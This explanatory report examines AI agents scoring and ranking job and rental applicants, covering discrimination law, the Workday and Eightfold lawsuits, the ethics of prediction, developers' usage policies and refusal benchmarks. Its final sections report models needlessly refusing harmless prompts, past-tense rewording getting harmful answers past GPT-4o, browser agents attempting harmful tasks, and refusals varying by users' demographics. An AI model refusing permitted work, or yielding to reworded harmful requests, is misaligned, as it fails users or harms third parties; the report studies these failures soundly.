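| Illinois | Amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act | 1 January 2026 | Bans employers from using AI with a discriminatory effect, or zip codes as a proxy for a protected group, and requires notice |
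| Colorado | Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 | Due at the end of June 2026, according to reports in March | Requires employers that use high-risk AI systems to take "reasonable care" to prevent discrimination |

Colorado's date comes from HR Dive (2026). Legislators had already postponed the law once, so employers there should check whether the date still holds. New York City's bias-audit rules apply in addition to the state's law.

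The lift company would have to be careful in Illinois, where giving points for living near the depot could easily amount to using zip codes as a proxy for race. In New Jersey, a landlord who asks an AI agent to score tenants could be liable for the score's unequal effects, even if he did not intend to discriminate.

These laws do not depend on the EEOC, but the Justice Department's argument could still affect them, because the equal protection guarantee also binds states. If the Supreme Court ever held that disparate-impact liability unconstitutionally pushes employers towards racial balancing, defendants would use the decision against state statutes too.

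### Mobley v. Workday

In a major American lawsuit about AI ranking, Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday, rather than the employers that rejected him, for discrimination by race, age and disability. Mobley is Black, over 40, and has anxiety and depression. By his account, he has applied since 2017 for more than 100 jobs at companies that screen applicants with Workday's software, and all of them rejected him. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later.

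Workday replied that it only sells software and isn't the employer. But Title VII defines "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer, and the federal laws on age and disability discrimination do the same. "Agent" here means a person or company that acts for an employer, not an AI agent.

In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let the case proceed on the theory that a company can be liable as an employer's agent if the employer has delegated a traditional function to it, such as rejecting applicants. According to Mobley's complaint, Workday's software recommends some candidates and rejects others, rather than just applying employers' criteria "in a rote way". The court saw no basis in the statutes for treating automated decisions differently from human ones, since otherwise an employer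 could avoid the law by replacing an outside recruiter with software that does the same thing.

Judge Rita Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical in which a vendor knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers that buy it don't know. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination, so if the vendor couldn't be liable either, nobody would be.

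The court dismissed Mobley's claim of intentional discrimination, according to Midpage's case summary, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. It also held that he hadn't shown Workday to be an employment agency, because such agencies find candidates for employers and his complaint didn't adequately allege that Workday did so. An AI agent that searches the web for suitable people and invites them to apply would be closer to that definition.

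In May 2025 Lin let the age claims proceed as a nationwide collective action. She thought common evidence could answer the main question, whether Workday's system has a disparate impact on people over 40, even though employers gave its recommendations different weight, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reported. Workday had told the court that its system rejected about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period, according to Labor and Employment Law Insights. Applicants who were 40 or older and had applied through the platform since 24 September 2020 had until 7 March 2026 to join by opting in.

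The certification is preliminary, and Workday can still argue after discovery that the applicants' situations are too different. The case continued through 2026:

- In March, Lin held that the federal age discrimination law allows job applicants to bring disparate-impact claims. HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held the opposite.
- By 1 June, she had ruled that Workday didn't have to hand over its bias-testing data, because attorney-client privilege protected it, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.
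- On 22 June, she let claims under California law proceed, because Workday allegedly runs its screening tools from its headquarters there.
- In early July, she refused to let Workday appeal immediately against the March ruling.

No court has yet found that Workday's tools disadvantage anyone. Workday denies the allegations and told HR Dive that it doesn't train its AI recruiting tools to use or identify race, age or disability. That would be a good defense against a claim of intentional discrimination but a weaker one against a disparate-impact claim, because a system that never sees a birth date can still mark people down for having graduated in 1995.

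The Justice Department's opinion has little bearing on the age claims because it expressly does not address age discrimination. Employers already have an easier defence against those claims, since they need to prove only that they relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

### What this means for whoever builds or runs an AI agent

An employer can't pass its liability on to an AI agent or the agent's supplier. The *Mobley* ruling makes the supplier a possible defendant but doesn't release the employer. Under California law, the supplier's liability doesn't depend on the employer's. In *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain that a business acting as an employer's agent in California is directly liable for its own conduct.

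A supplier's liability depends mainly on whether its AI agent just applies the employer's criteria or takes part in the decision. If the agent checks whether each applicant for the lift job holds the required licence, the supplier can plausibly say that the employer made the decision. That defence is much weaker if the employer types "find me the best technicians" and the agent chooses the criteria, ranks the applicants and emails the rejections. Fixing the criteria in advance, which validation requires anyway, would therefore help the supplier in court.

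It is less clear whether a company that only develops the underlying model would be liable. Workday sells hiring software to employers who know what they are buying, but the developer of a general-purpose model may not know that a customer is using it to reject technicians. The developer could argue that the employer never delegated hiring to it, and a usage policy against such decisions might support that argument. But the *Mobley* court looked at the function the employer handed over, not at how the software performs it, and a general-purpose agent can perform the same function as Workday's product. No court seems to have decided this question.

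A log of ranking criteria helps a rejected applicant identify a specific practice to challenge. It also helps the employer, who would struggle to prove that a criterion is job-related without knowing what it was. Bias tests involve a similar trade-off. Workday used privilege to keep its test data from the plaintiffs, but a company that wants to show a court its good results will usually have to waive that protection and disclose the bad ones too.

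A collective action might be harder if an AI agent invents new criteria for every vacancy. The applicants in the Workday case can argue that one system treated them all in the same way. The supplier of such an agent could reply that there was no common practice, only thousands of separate rankings. Applicants would then have to show that the agent's rankings are consistent enough to count as a practice, probably by giving it the same CVs many times and recording whom it ranks low.

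## If data about a person predicts well, is it fair to use?

Suppose a call centre has an AI agent go through the old social media posts of 1,000 people it hired. Of the 500 who often posted after midnight before they applied, 40% were still in the job a year later, compared with 60% of the 500 who rarely did. The correlation between posting habits and staying is 0.2, about the same as the correlation between unstructured interview ratings and job performance. The manager now wants the agent to rank new applicants by when they post.

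American selection law would probably allow this. Length of service counts as a measure of performance if it matters in the job, so the 1,000 records amount to a criterion-related study. If the ranking doesn't disadvantage any protected group, the employer doesn't need the study. In the EU, the same ranking could be social scoring, because the posts come from applicants' private lives and a low score keeps them from getting a job.

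The manager could reply that the data shows a connection between posting and quitting. The European Commission asks whether data has an "apparent connection" to the purpose of the score. It doesn't specify in its guidelines whether a correlation is enough, but its examples suggest that it isn't. It lists a life insurer's use of a bank's spending data as a prohibited practice, although the insurer would have little reason to want the data unless it predicted claims. In another example, which FPF reports, an authority uses students' internet connections, family status and level of education to look for fraud in student housing grants. The Commission finds these criteria neither relevant nor justified, and doesn't ask how well they predict fraud. It does let advertisers target people by their preferences, within consumer and data protection law, but a badly chosen advert does less harm than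 the loss of a job.

### The case for prediction

If the call centre ignores the posts, it still has to choose among the applicants, often by hunch, and hunches have a poor record. In a 2013 meta-analysis, Nathan Kuncel and colleagues found that fixed formulas for combining information about applicants predicted job performance more than 50% better than experts who weighed up such information in their heads. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 companies that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. Employees hired with the test stayed about 15% longer, and managers who often overruled it ended up with worse hires.

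Prediction can also help people whom recruiters overlook. In a field experiment on white-collar hiring, Bo Cowgill had a machine-learning model pick candidates for interview. Its picks were 14% more likely to pass the interview and receive an offer. The gains came largely from applicants without elite degrees, referrals or previous experience.

Both systems used material that applicants had submitted for the purpose, a test in one case and a CV in the other. They are good evidence for scoring by formula, but they don't show that employers need to read anyone's posts. They also learned from real outcomes. An agent that a small employer asks "who will stay longest?" has no outcomes to learn from, and will probably repeat common beliefs about loyal employees.

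### Objections to predictive scoring

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) criticise systems that use machine learning predictions about individuals to make decisions about them in *Against Predictive Optimization*. They found 47 possible examples in 387 articles, reports and web pages, and examined eight closely, including HireVue's hiring platform. They raise seven objections and conclude that developers and users should have to justify such systems, rather than critics having to prove harm each time. Their evidence on hiring is thinner than their evidence on criminal justice. For HireVue, they rate the evidence as concrete for three objections (unrepresentative training data, no good way to contest a score, and applicants gaming the system) and partial for the other four.

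One of the seven is that a good prediction can lead to a bad decision. The late posters may be quitting because the call centre's shifts start at seven in the morning. Offering them evening shifts might keep them, but an employer would not learn that from a ranking by predicted tenure. Defenders of prediction, such as Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, answer that some decisions require only a forecast. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs to know if it will rain, not what causes rain. Wang and colleagues say they found no real case so simple. Hiring comes closer than most, since an employer with one vacancy has to pick someone, but even then the employer can change the job.

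Predictors can also stand in for protected traits, as living near the depot did for race in the lift company's ranking. Posting late at night could stand in for national origin, since some people who do it are immigrants talking to relatives in other time zones. Deleting the protected trait from the data does little good when so many other variables carry the same information. In 2013 Michal Kosinski and colleagues showed that a model could tell Black from white American Facebook users in 95% of cases, using only the pages they had "liked".

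Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst point out in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016) that the choice of what to predict can exclude people. If one group leaves jobs sooner, perhaps because colleagues treat its members badly, a model that predicts tenure will give the whole group lower scores, including people who would have worked as well as anyone. Barocas and Selbst doubted that Title VII would help much, because an employer can defend a practice by showing that it predicts a legitimate outcome, and data mining finds such predictors even when the pattern reflects past prejudice.

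Some correlations don't last. In Kosinski's data, liking "Curly Fries" was among the best predictors of high intelligence, but there is little reason to expect that to hold for long. Applicants also adapt. If half of the late posters learn about the call centre's rule and schedule their posts for the morning, the group that appears to post early contains 750 people, of whom 53% will stay. Hiring only from that group then beats hiring at random by about 3 percentage points, instead of 10. The late posters who hadn't heard about the rule still get rejected. Wang and colleagues argue more generally that gaming favours people who know how a system works.

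An applicant can't do much about a low score of this kind. They can't change when they posted, and there is no error to correct, because they really did post at 1 a.m. Yet 40 of every 100 late posters would have stayed for the year. To give them a fair hearing, the employer would have to explain the score and have someone review appeals, which would use up much of the time the agent saved.

The ranking also affects people who never apply. If employers score private life, cautious people will change how they behave in private, and a validity coefficient doesn't measure that harm. The evidence for such chilling effects comes mostly from studies of government surveillance. Jonathon Penney found that traffic to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics fell after the 2013 revelations about the US National Security Agency. Compared with government surveillance, scoring by employers might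 have less effect on what people read, but it probably has more effect on what they post under their own names.

Finally, one score can shut a person out everywhere it is used. Wang and colleagues accept a lower bar for hiring than for pre-trial detention because applicants can usually try other employers with different criteria. That reason fails if the other employers use the same vendor. Suppose a method wrongly rejects 30% of good applicants. If five employers make independent mistakes, about one good applicant in 400 is wrongly rejected by all five. If the five share one score, 30% are. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that arbitrary rejection across a whole field is a serious wrong, even though arbitrary rejection by one employer may not be. They suggest adding some randomness. Wang and colleagues likewise propose partial lotteries, which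 draw at random from everyone who meets a minimum standard.

### Why the source of the data matters

The best-known account of this is the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which she developed in *Privacy in Context* (2010). According to the theory, each area of social life has norms for how information should flow. They cover whom the information is about, who sends and receives it, what type it is and on what terms it is shared. Suppose a patient tells a doctor about a drinking problem in confidence, and the doctor tells the patient's employer. The information is still true and could help predict absences, but it has gone to the wrong person on the wrong terms. Public posts have norms too, so on this view, the fact that people made information public themselves doesn't settle whether it is fair to use.

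One objection is that norms change. If employers screen posts for ten years, applicants will come to expect it. Nissenbaum answers that an existing norm is only a presumption, and that a new flow of information can be acceptable if it better serves the purposes and values of the context. The call centre's manager could also use this argument to defend screening, since hiring exists to match people with jobs and the posts help with that. But talking to friends also has a purpose, and screening damages it. The manager can use the theory to identify what to weigh, but not to decide how much weight each side should get.

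Philosophers of discrimination start from how a decision treats people rather than where its data came from. Hellman argues in *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008) that distinguishing between people is wrong when it demeans some of them, and that history and convention determine what is demeaning. Rejecting women as a group demeans them, but rejecting people who post late hardly does, because no society has treated late posters as inferior. A common reply is that being shut out of work harms people whether or not anyone demeans them.

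Benjamin Eidelson, in *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015), traces the wrong of discrimination to disrespect, which includes failing to treat people as individuals. He thinks treating people as individuals is compatible with using statistics, but requires giving reasonable weight to evidence of how they have chosen to live. On this view, the main problem with the call centre's ranking would be that it leaves such evidence out. An applicant who posts at 1 a.m. might also have spent six years in her last job. Frederick Schauer had argued earlier that this kind of evidence also relies on generalisation, since some people with six steady years quit in a month. He has a point, but her work record is still much better evidence of whether she will stay than her posting times.

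Neither Hellman nor Eidelson gives a clear reason to forbid the call centre's ranking if posting times are one factor among several. Nissenbaum offers the best argument against it, but American selection law has no equivalent of her argument.

### Where the two tests disagree

| Question | American selection law | European ban on social scoring |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does it matter where the data came from? | Not in itself | Yes |
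| Is good prediction a defence? | Usually, if the score is job-related and no equally good alternative excludes fewer people | Not by itself |
| Must a protected group be worse off? | Yes | No |
| Can a harsh consequence make a score unlawful? | Not in itself | Yes, if it is out of proportion to the behaviour |

A handwriting score has the opposite problem to the call centre's ranking, which is valid but looks like social scoring. Some employers, notably in France, have judged applicants' character from their handwriting, and an agent could now do it from a scan. Schmidt and Hunter's 1998 review put the correlation between such judgements and job performance at 0.02, practically nothing. But the ban on social scoring probably doesn't apply, because the applicant wrote the letter for this employer and the agent scores it only once. American law wouldn't prohibit it either, unless the scores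 happened to exclude a protected group. Other laws may restrict it. The French labour code, for example, requires recruitment methods to be relevant to their purpose.

A score can also be disproportionate without disadvantaging any protected group. A warehouse might use an agent to score staff on a year of clock-in records, and bar anyone who was five minutes late three times from promotion for five years. If lateness is equally common in every group, nobody has a disparate-impact claim. The records come from work and may well predict future lateness, but five years is a severe penalty for being a total of 15 minutes late, and the European ban could apply on that ground alone.

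### Credit history

Employers who check credit reports usually say that people in financial trouble are more likely to steal, or that people who pay their bills carefully also work carefully. Jeremy Bernerth and colleagues tested both ideas in 2012, using employees' FICO scores and their supervisors' ratings. Employees with higher credit scores tended to get better ratings for their work tasks, but credit scores had no significant relationship with misconduct at work. So the evidence supports the claim about careful work but not the claim about theft, which employers tend to stress more.

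Credit history is also partly a record of bad luck. Someone who loses a job may miss payments, which then makes it harder to find another job. At least ten US states restrict employers' credit checks for most jobs, partly for this reason.

The bans may not have helped the people they were meant for. In *Deleting a Signal*, Alexander Bartik and Scott Nelson found that the bans reduced the rate at which Black jobseekers found work by about three percentage points. They attribute this to employers relying instead on interviews and other methods that were less accurate for Black applicants. Legislators who ban an unfair predictor should therefore consider what employers will use instead.

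Under the European test, the answer probably depends on the job. Unpaid debts have some connection to managing clients' money, but it's hard to see how they relate to cleaning offices.

### Social media screening

The call centre's result would be unusual. In the most direct study, from 2016, Chad Van Iddekinge and colleagues had recruiters rate the Facebook profiles of students applying for jobs, and later followed the students into work. The correlation between the recruiters' ratings and supervisors' ratings of performance was between −0.13 and −0.04, and the correlation with whether people quit was almost exactly zero. The recruiters' ratings also tended to favour women and white applicants. On this evidence, social media screening does badly on both tests, since it uses data from private life and doesn't predict performance.

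These were human recruiters looking at profiles without a formula. A model trained on outcomes might find patterns they missed, but its vendor would have to show that for each job.

Employers who look at profiles also see things they shouldn't consider. Alessandro Acquisti and Christina Fong sent applications to more than 4,000 US employers and put the candidates' religion or sexual orientation only on social media. In more Republican areas, the Muslim candidate got fewer callbacks than the Christian one. They found no such difference between the gay and the straight candidate.

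### Personality and video interviews

The doubts about recorded interviews are mostly about validity. The source of the data is rarely a problem, because applicants answer the questions for the employer. Wang and colleagues cite AUCs from 0.68 to 0.81 for HireVue's models across several industries. The AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen successful employee above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one, so 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. At 0.68, the model ranks about one pair in three in the wrong order. The article that reported these figures also said that anything above 0.60 distinguishes the two groups "fairly well", but Wang and colleagues found no evidence for this. They add that HireVue trains its models on existing employees, a weakness that Albemarle's study shared.

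The measure of success also matters. For a tutor, it might be the average rating from clients, but students' ratings of their teachers are notoriously biased. For a flight attendant, it might be staying in the job for a year.

Academic results on personality scores are mixed. Louis Hickman and colleagues (2022) trained models on more than 1,000 mock video interviews. Models trained to match interviewers' impressions of personality showed some validity in new samples, but models trained on people's descriptions of themselves showed little. Commercial tools can be cruder. In 2021 journalists at the German broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk tested one called Retorio and found that putting on glasses or sitting in front of a bookshelf changed the personality scores. The same year, HireVue announced that it had stopped analysing facial expressions, and said they added little to what applicants said.

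### The right to see and correct a report

An applicant who doesn't know a score exists can't object to it on any of these grounds. In the United States, the main remedy is the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970, which covers much more than credit. Its sponsor, Senator William Proxmire, told the Senate about a company with files on 45 million people, including information about their drinking and adultery, gathered largely from conversations with neighbours. The Senate's report on the bill warned that a rejected person who doesn't know about such a file has "no opportunity to be confronted with the charges against him".

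The Act applies to "consumer reports", which include information on someone's character, reputation, personal characteristics or way of life, if a consumer reporting agency supplies it for decisions on jobs, credit or insurance. When an employer wants such a report, the process goes roughly like this:

1. The employer tells the applicant in a separate document, gets written permission, and certifies to the agency that it will follow the rules.
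2. Before rejecting the applicant because of the report, it gives them a copy and a summary of their rights.
3. If it goes ahead, it sends a notice that identifies the agency.
4. The applicant can dispute errors, and the agency usually has 30 days to investigate.

On 20 January 2026, two jobseekers, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued the hiring-software company Eightfold AI for ignoring these duties. Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* (2026) describes the alleged product as "hidden credit reports". According to the jobseekers' *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act*, Eightfold scores applicants from 0 to 5 on their "likelihood of success", using sources that include social media profiles, location data and internet activity. Employers typically look only at people with high scores. According to the allegations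 summarised in Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026), the software also labels people as a "team player" or an "introvert".

The plaintiffs need to prove only that Eightfold produced consumer reports without following the procedure, not that the scores are biased or inaccurate. The National Law Review puts the damages at $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation, so a class of one million applicants could claim between $100 million and $1 billion.

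Eightfold denies that it is a consumer reporting agency. It moved to dismiss the case in April, arguing that the Act doesn't cover software that analyses applicants' submissions for an employer's internal use, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026) summarises a July brief in which the company added that it doesn't compile files on applicants from third-party sources or sell reports. TechTarget's opinion piece *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026) argues that legislators should decide whether such old laws extend to AI developers.

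Much depends on whether Eightfold adds outside data. If it only compares CVs with job descriptions, it resembles a tool that the employer operates. If it adds facts from elsewhere, it is much closer to the companies Proxmire described. At this stage a judge generally has to assume that plausible allegations are true, which favours the plaintiffs on that point. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency that administers the Act, similarly said in 2024 that a company could count as a reporting agency if it generated scores with data from sources other than the employer receiving the scores. But the Bureau withdrew that guidance in May 2025.

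The case is now in federal court in California. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, still described it as undecided on 1 October, and no ruling on the motion seems to have appeared by early December.

Even if the plaintiffs win, the Act has two limits that matter for AI agents. It mainly lets people correct facts. An applicant can dispute a false criminal conviction, but it's much less clear how anyone would dispute a score of 2 out of 5. The Act also depends on a third party supplying the report. If an employer uses its own agent to search the web and build the same profile, it can argue that no reporting agency is involved, and the applicant may never see the file or be able to correct it.

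## What do AI developers' rules forbid, and when do models refuse?

Large AI developers generally forbid customers from letting a model alone decide who gets a job or a flat, and OpenAI and Anthropic also forbid some scoring of people. These rules bind the customer, but whether a model refuses a forbidden request depends on how its developer trained it. Researchers have hardly tested whether models refuse requests for social scoring.

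### OpenAI's ban on classifying people

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid evaluating or classifying individuals by their "social behavior, personal traits, or biometric data". This includes social scoring, profiling and inferring sensitive attributes. Neighbouring clauses on facial recognition databases and on using someone's likeness make an exception for consent, but this one doesn't. It also applies regardless of what happens to the person afterwards, which is the main question under the European ban.

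Read literally, the clause covers a lot of ordinary assessment. A manager who wants help writing a yearly review will mention how the employee gets on with colleagues, which is social behaviour, and how reliable they are, which is a personal trait. Under that reading, a teacher also couldn't ask for help with a report on how a pupil behaves in class.

OpenAI can hardly mean this, because the same document forbids customers from automating actions that materially affect people in areas such as employment, housing, education and credit "without human review". Reviewers would have much less to review if customers couldn't use the models to assess applicants.

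OpenAI probably took the clause from the AI Act and shortened it. Five of the six uses that its privacy section rules out completely resemble practices banned by Article 5, such as inferring emotions at work. The scoring clause keeps the first half of the Act's definition and drops the second, about unrelated contexts and disproportionate treatment. OpenAI's help page *Complying with the EU AI Act’s Prohibited Practices Requirements* includes the missing half and describes the ban much as the Act does. But the page explains European law to customers in the EU. OpenAI doesn't state there that its own clause is equally narrow, so an employer in Ohio can't safely rely on the page.

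The broad wording lets OpenAI cut off a scoring scheme without showing that it harmed anyone. Customers can appeal, and OpenAI may grant exceptions to particular partners. The wording mainly hurts careful customers, who may give up a harmless use because the text seems to forbid it.

### Anthropic's rules on scores and rankings

The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which took effect on 12 November 2026, prohibits using the company's Claude models to score individuals "without notification or their consent" on their "trustworthiness or social behavior". But it allows customers to rank job candidates and tenants under certain conditions.

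Two earlier versions of Anthropic's policy were stricter about social scoring, with no exception for people who had been notified or had agreed. Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) banned businesses from social scoring and from making automated decisions about employment or housing. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) extended the scoring ban to all users, but allowed hiring and housing decisions if a professional in the field reviewed them and the customer disclosed the use of AI.

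The exception could be very wide. "Without notification or their consent" most naturally describes a case where both are missing, so notice alone would be enough. The landlord could then score tenants' trustworthiness if he said so in his advert, and a city with a points scheme like Meritown's could satisfy the clause by announcing the scheme. On a stricter reading, the landlord needs both notice and consent, although consent means little from someone who badly needs a flat. The European ban has no such exception.

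In other cases Anthropic's clause is stricter than the European ban. The ban probably allows an online shop to secretly score its customers for payment fraud using only their past purchases. But the score measures trustworthiness, so the shop would have to tell its customers before using Claude for it. Anthropic's policy permits analysis that people have agreed to, and gives fraud detection on a financial account as an example.

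Another Anthropic rule applies to the landlord and the manager with the loyalty rating. It prohibits tracking a person's online activities or communications without consent, including through data collected earlier. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claudes neue Usage Policy*, warns that this can cover software that goes through employees' old chat messages. Notifying the employees isn't enough. The policy also bans inferring people's emotions except for medical or safety reasons, and unlike the AI Act's ban, this one isn't limited to work and education.

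### When a person has to review the ranking

Anthropic's list of "high-risk" recommendations includes ranking job candidates, ranking rental applications and setting priority in medical triage. A customer who uses Claude for any of these has two duties:

- A qualified person must "meaningfully review" the recommendation, with authority to change it, before anyone acts on it.
- The person whom the decision concerns must be told clearly that AI was involved, though not which model.

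For about a year, many employers could argue that these duties didn't apply to them. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) limited the duties to "consumer-facing" model output and excluded dealings between businesses. A CV ranking goes to a recruiter, and the applicants never see it. A company that sold a CV screener to employers could therefore call this business to business, even though 39 people might miss out on a job because of the ranking. On that reading, the policy gave no right to a human check to the applicants who most needed one.

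The current text closes this gap because the duties now apply to "anyone" who uses the products to make a high-risk recommendation. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes as clarifications, and Cornelißen reports that, according to Anthropic, the duties are the same as before. That is accurate for review and disclosure, but the wording now covers customers who could previously claim to be exempt.

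Under one of the two remaining exclusions, the duties don't apply when Claude follows a fixed rule and exercises no judgement about the individual, such as when it checks whether each applicant for the lift job holds the required licence. This exclusion doesn't cover judging whether someone's earlier work resembles the new job, because that takes more than a fixed rule, even if the employer has approved the criteria.

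The policy also excludes internal summaries and analysis that are not the final recommendation. An employer might claim that a ranking is only internal analysis, but this argument is weak because the high-risk list includes ranking candidates. The argument would be stronger for 40 one-paragraph summaries, even though a lukewarm summary can get a candidate rejected about as effectively as a low rank.

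Anthropic doesn't define how much a reviewer must read. A recruiter who opens only the top five CVs accepts the agent's judgement of the other 35. That is hard to call a meaningful review of the ranking, but the main reason to use an agent is to avoid reading every CV.

### Google, xAI and Meta

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* forbids automated decisions made "without human supervision" that materially harm people's rights in employment, housing and similar fields. The older *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* banned automated decisions in such fields without mentioning supervision. In *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, Google said that the rewording introduced no new policies and didn't change enforcement. If so, Google was already exempting supervised decisions from the older ban. OpenAI may well make the same exception to its clause on personal traits,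 but customers can't know whether it does.

xAI's rules now go under the name SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy*. They prohibit "high-stakes automated decisions" about people, such as decisions on credit, jobs or housing, and the clause doesn't mention human review. An employer could argue that a decision isn't automated if a person makes it after reading the ranking.

Meta's policy for Llama 4, a family of models it released in 2025, forbids discrimination and other unlawful or harmful conduct in employment, credit and housing, but has no clause on social scoring. Customers can download Llama and run it on their own computers, where Meta can't see what they do with it.

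| Developer | What the rule forbids | What makes it acceptable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Classifying people by social behaviour or personal traits | Nothing, on a literal reading |
| OpenAI | Automating high-stakes actions in employment, housing and other areas | Human review |
| Anthropic | Scoring people's trustworthiness or social behaviour | Notification or consent |
| Anthropic | High-risk recommendations, such as ranking candidates or tenants | Review by a qualified person, and disclosure |
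| Google | Automated decisions that materially harm people's rights | Human supervision |
| SpaceXSI | High-stakes automated decisions about people | Nothing in the clause itself |

An agent that ranks 40 applicants and immediately emails 39 rejections would break the rules of all four developers in the table. Under Anthropic's policy, the customer is responsible for what the agent does through its tools, so an employer is responsible for the emails even if the agent sent them on its own initiative.

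A developer may not often notice when a customer breaks its rules. A request to rank 40 CVs looks the same whether or not a recruiter later reads them all and informs the applicants, because both happen outside the conversation. Anthropic can now warn, limit or suspend a customer on suspicion of a violation, whereas the previous version of its rules required it to learn of one, as Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*. But a single landlord's requests would rarely arouse suspicion.

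Outsiders also know little about enforcement. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) reported that only 3 of 10 leading developers disclosed how they enforced their policies, and only 2 gave users any justification when they enforced them. These figures are more than two years old. A rejected applicant usually can't enforce the policy, since the agreement is between the developer and the employer.

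### What developers tell the models

Anthropic and OpenAI also publish documents on how their models should behave, and these influence refusals more than the usage policies do.

Anthropic trains Claude using a document called *Claude's Constitution* and published a new version in January 2026. Its few absolute prohibitions cover matters such as biological weapons and attacks on power grids, but not social scoring. In most other cases, Claude is supposed to weigh the benefits of helping against the possible harms, considering factors such as privacy, freedom from undue surveillance, and equal and fair treatment. The constitution also warns against refusing reasonable requests by citing unlikely harms and against assuming bad intentions on thin evidence.

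The constitution protects applicants less firmly than it protects users. A business that builds a product on Claude may not turn it against the product's users, for instance by having it discriminate against them illegally. But when a recruiter uses Claude to rank CVs, the recruiter is the user and the applicants are third parties. Claude should consider the applicants' interests, but how it does so is left much more to its judgement.

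Under the 2025 versions of OpenAI's equivalent, the *Model Spec*, models should not discriminate on protected traits such as race or disability unless doing so is lawful and relevant. They should also be careful when asked to compile a profile of a private person from scattered sources. The first principle applies directly to hiring, and the second to the landlord who wants tenants' social media accounts searched. Neither specifies when a "trust score" is acceptable.

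So a model can comply with a request that the usage policy forbids, or refuse one that the policy allows. Anthropic's scoring clause makes such mismatches almost unavoidable, because the clause depends on whether the tenants received a notice, which the landlord may not mention.

A model can also comply with part of a request. In August 2025, with GPT-5, OpenAI described a training method called "safe completions", which rewards the model for giving as much help as it safely can. A model trained this way might answer the landlord's request with a ranking based on references and income that leaves out the holiday photos. A count of refusals would not distinguish that answer from full compliance.

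### Tests of whether models refuse

The most relevant benchmark is AIR-Bench 2024, by Yi Zeng and colleagues. They sorted the uses prohibited by eight government regulations and 16 company policies into 314 categories, and wrote 5,694 prompts requesting those uses. The categories include social scoring and automated decisions about employment and housing. Another model graded each answer on whether the tested model refused.

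Refusal rates varied widely among 2024 models. Anthropic's Claude models refused roughly nine prompts in ten, while Databricks' DBRX Instruct refused fewer than one in five. These rates are averages over every kind of harm, from bomb-making to copyright infringement, so they don't show how a model responds to a request for a tenant score.

The results for social scoring alone would be imprecise, because 5,694 prompts in 314 categories average only about 18 per category. If a model refused 9 of 18 such prompts, the 95% confidence interval for its true refusal rate would run from roughly 27% to 73%. A sample of that size can distinguish a model that always refuses from one that never does, but most comparisons are harder.

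AIR-Bench also contains only prompts that its authors think a model should refuse. A model that refused every request, even one to rank CVs against a job description, would get a perfect score.

XSTest (2023), by Paul Röttger and colleagues, tests whether models refuse needlessly. It contains 250 harmless prompts that superficially resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process, and 200 similar prompts that are unsafe. Meta's Llama 2 completely refused 38% of the harmless prompts with its standard instructions and 14% without them. The model seems to have reacted partly to alarming words, and a general instruction to be safe made this worse.

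Justin Cui and colleagues found a similar pattern on a much larger scale in *OR-Bench* (2024), which has 80,000 prompts that seem risky but are harmless. Among the models they tested, those that refused more toxic prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of nearly 0.9. None of the benchmark's ten categories is about assessing people, so it's unclear how often the same models would have refused a legitimate request to rank people.

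Rewording can also get a harmful request past a model. Maksym Andriushchenko and Nicolas Flammarion (2024) put harmful requests into the past tense, asking how people used to do something instead of how to do it. They got harmful answers from GPT-4o for 1% of the requests in their original wording, and for 88% when they tried up to 20 past-tense versions of each. Part of that increase comes from having 20 attempts, but the model had learned to refuse certain phrasings better than the underlying request.

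Refusals can also depend on who is asking. Victoria Li, Yida Chen and Naomi Saphra (2024) gave GPT-3.5 short biographies of invented users. The model refused requests for censored or illegal information more often when the user was young, female or Asian American.

Models that behave safely in chat may not do so when they use tools as agents. Priyanshu Kumar and colleagues (2024) gave models control of a web browser and tested them on 100 harmful tasks. After people had reworded the requests, an agent based on GPT-4o attempted 98 of the tasks, and one based on o1-preview attempted 63. Similarly, an agent might decline to rate tenants' trustworthiness in a chat but fill in a spreadsheet column headed "trust" that it finds partway through a task.

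Developers have since replaced all the models tested, so these results are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does now. There seems to be no published refusal rate for social scoring on the models of late 2026.

### Forced choices

A chat model asked directly whose life is worth more will normally answer that all lives have equal worth. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues tested models indirectly, by having each model choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes. They then gave each outcome a number, called its utility, which was higher the more often the model chose that outcome.

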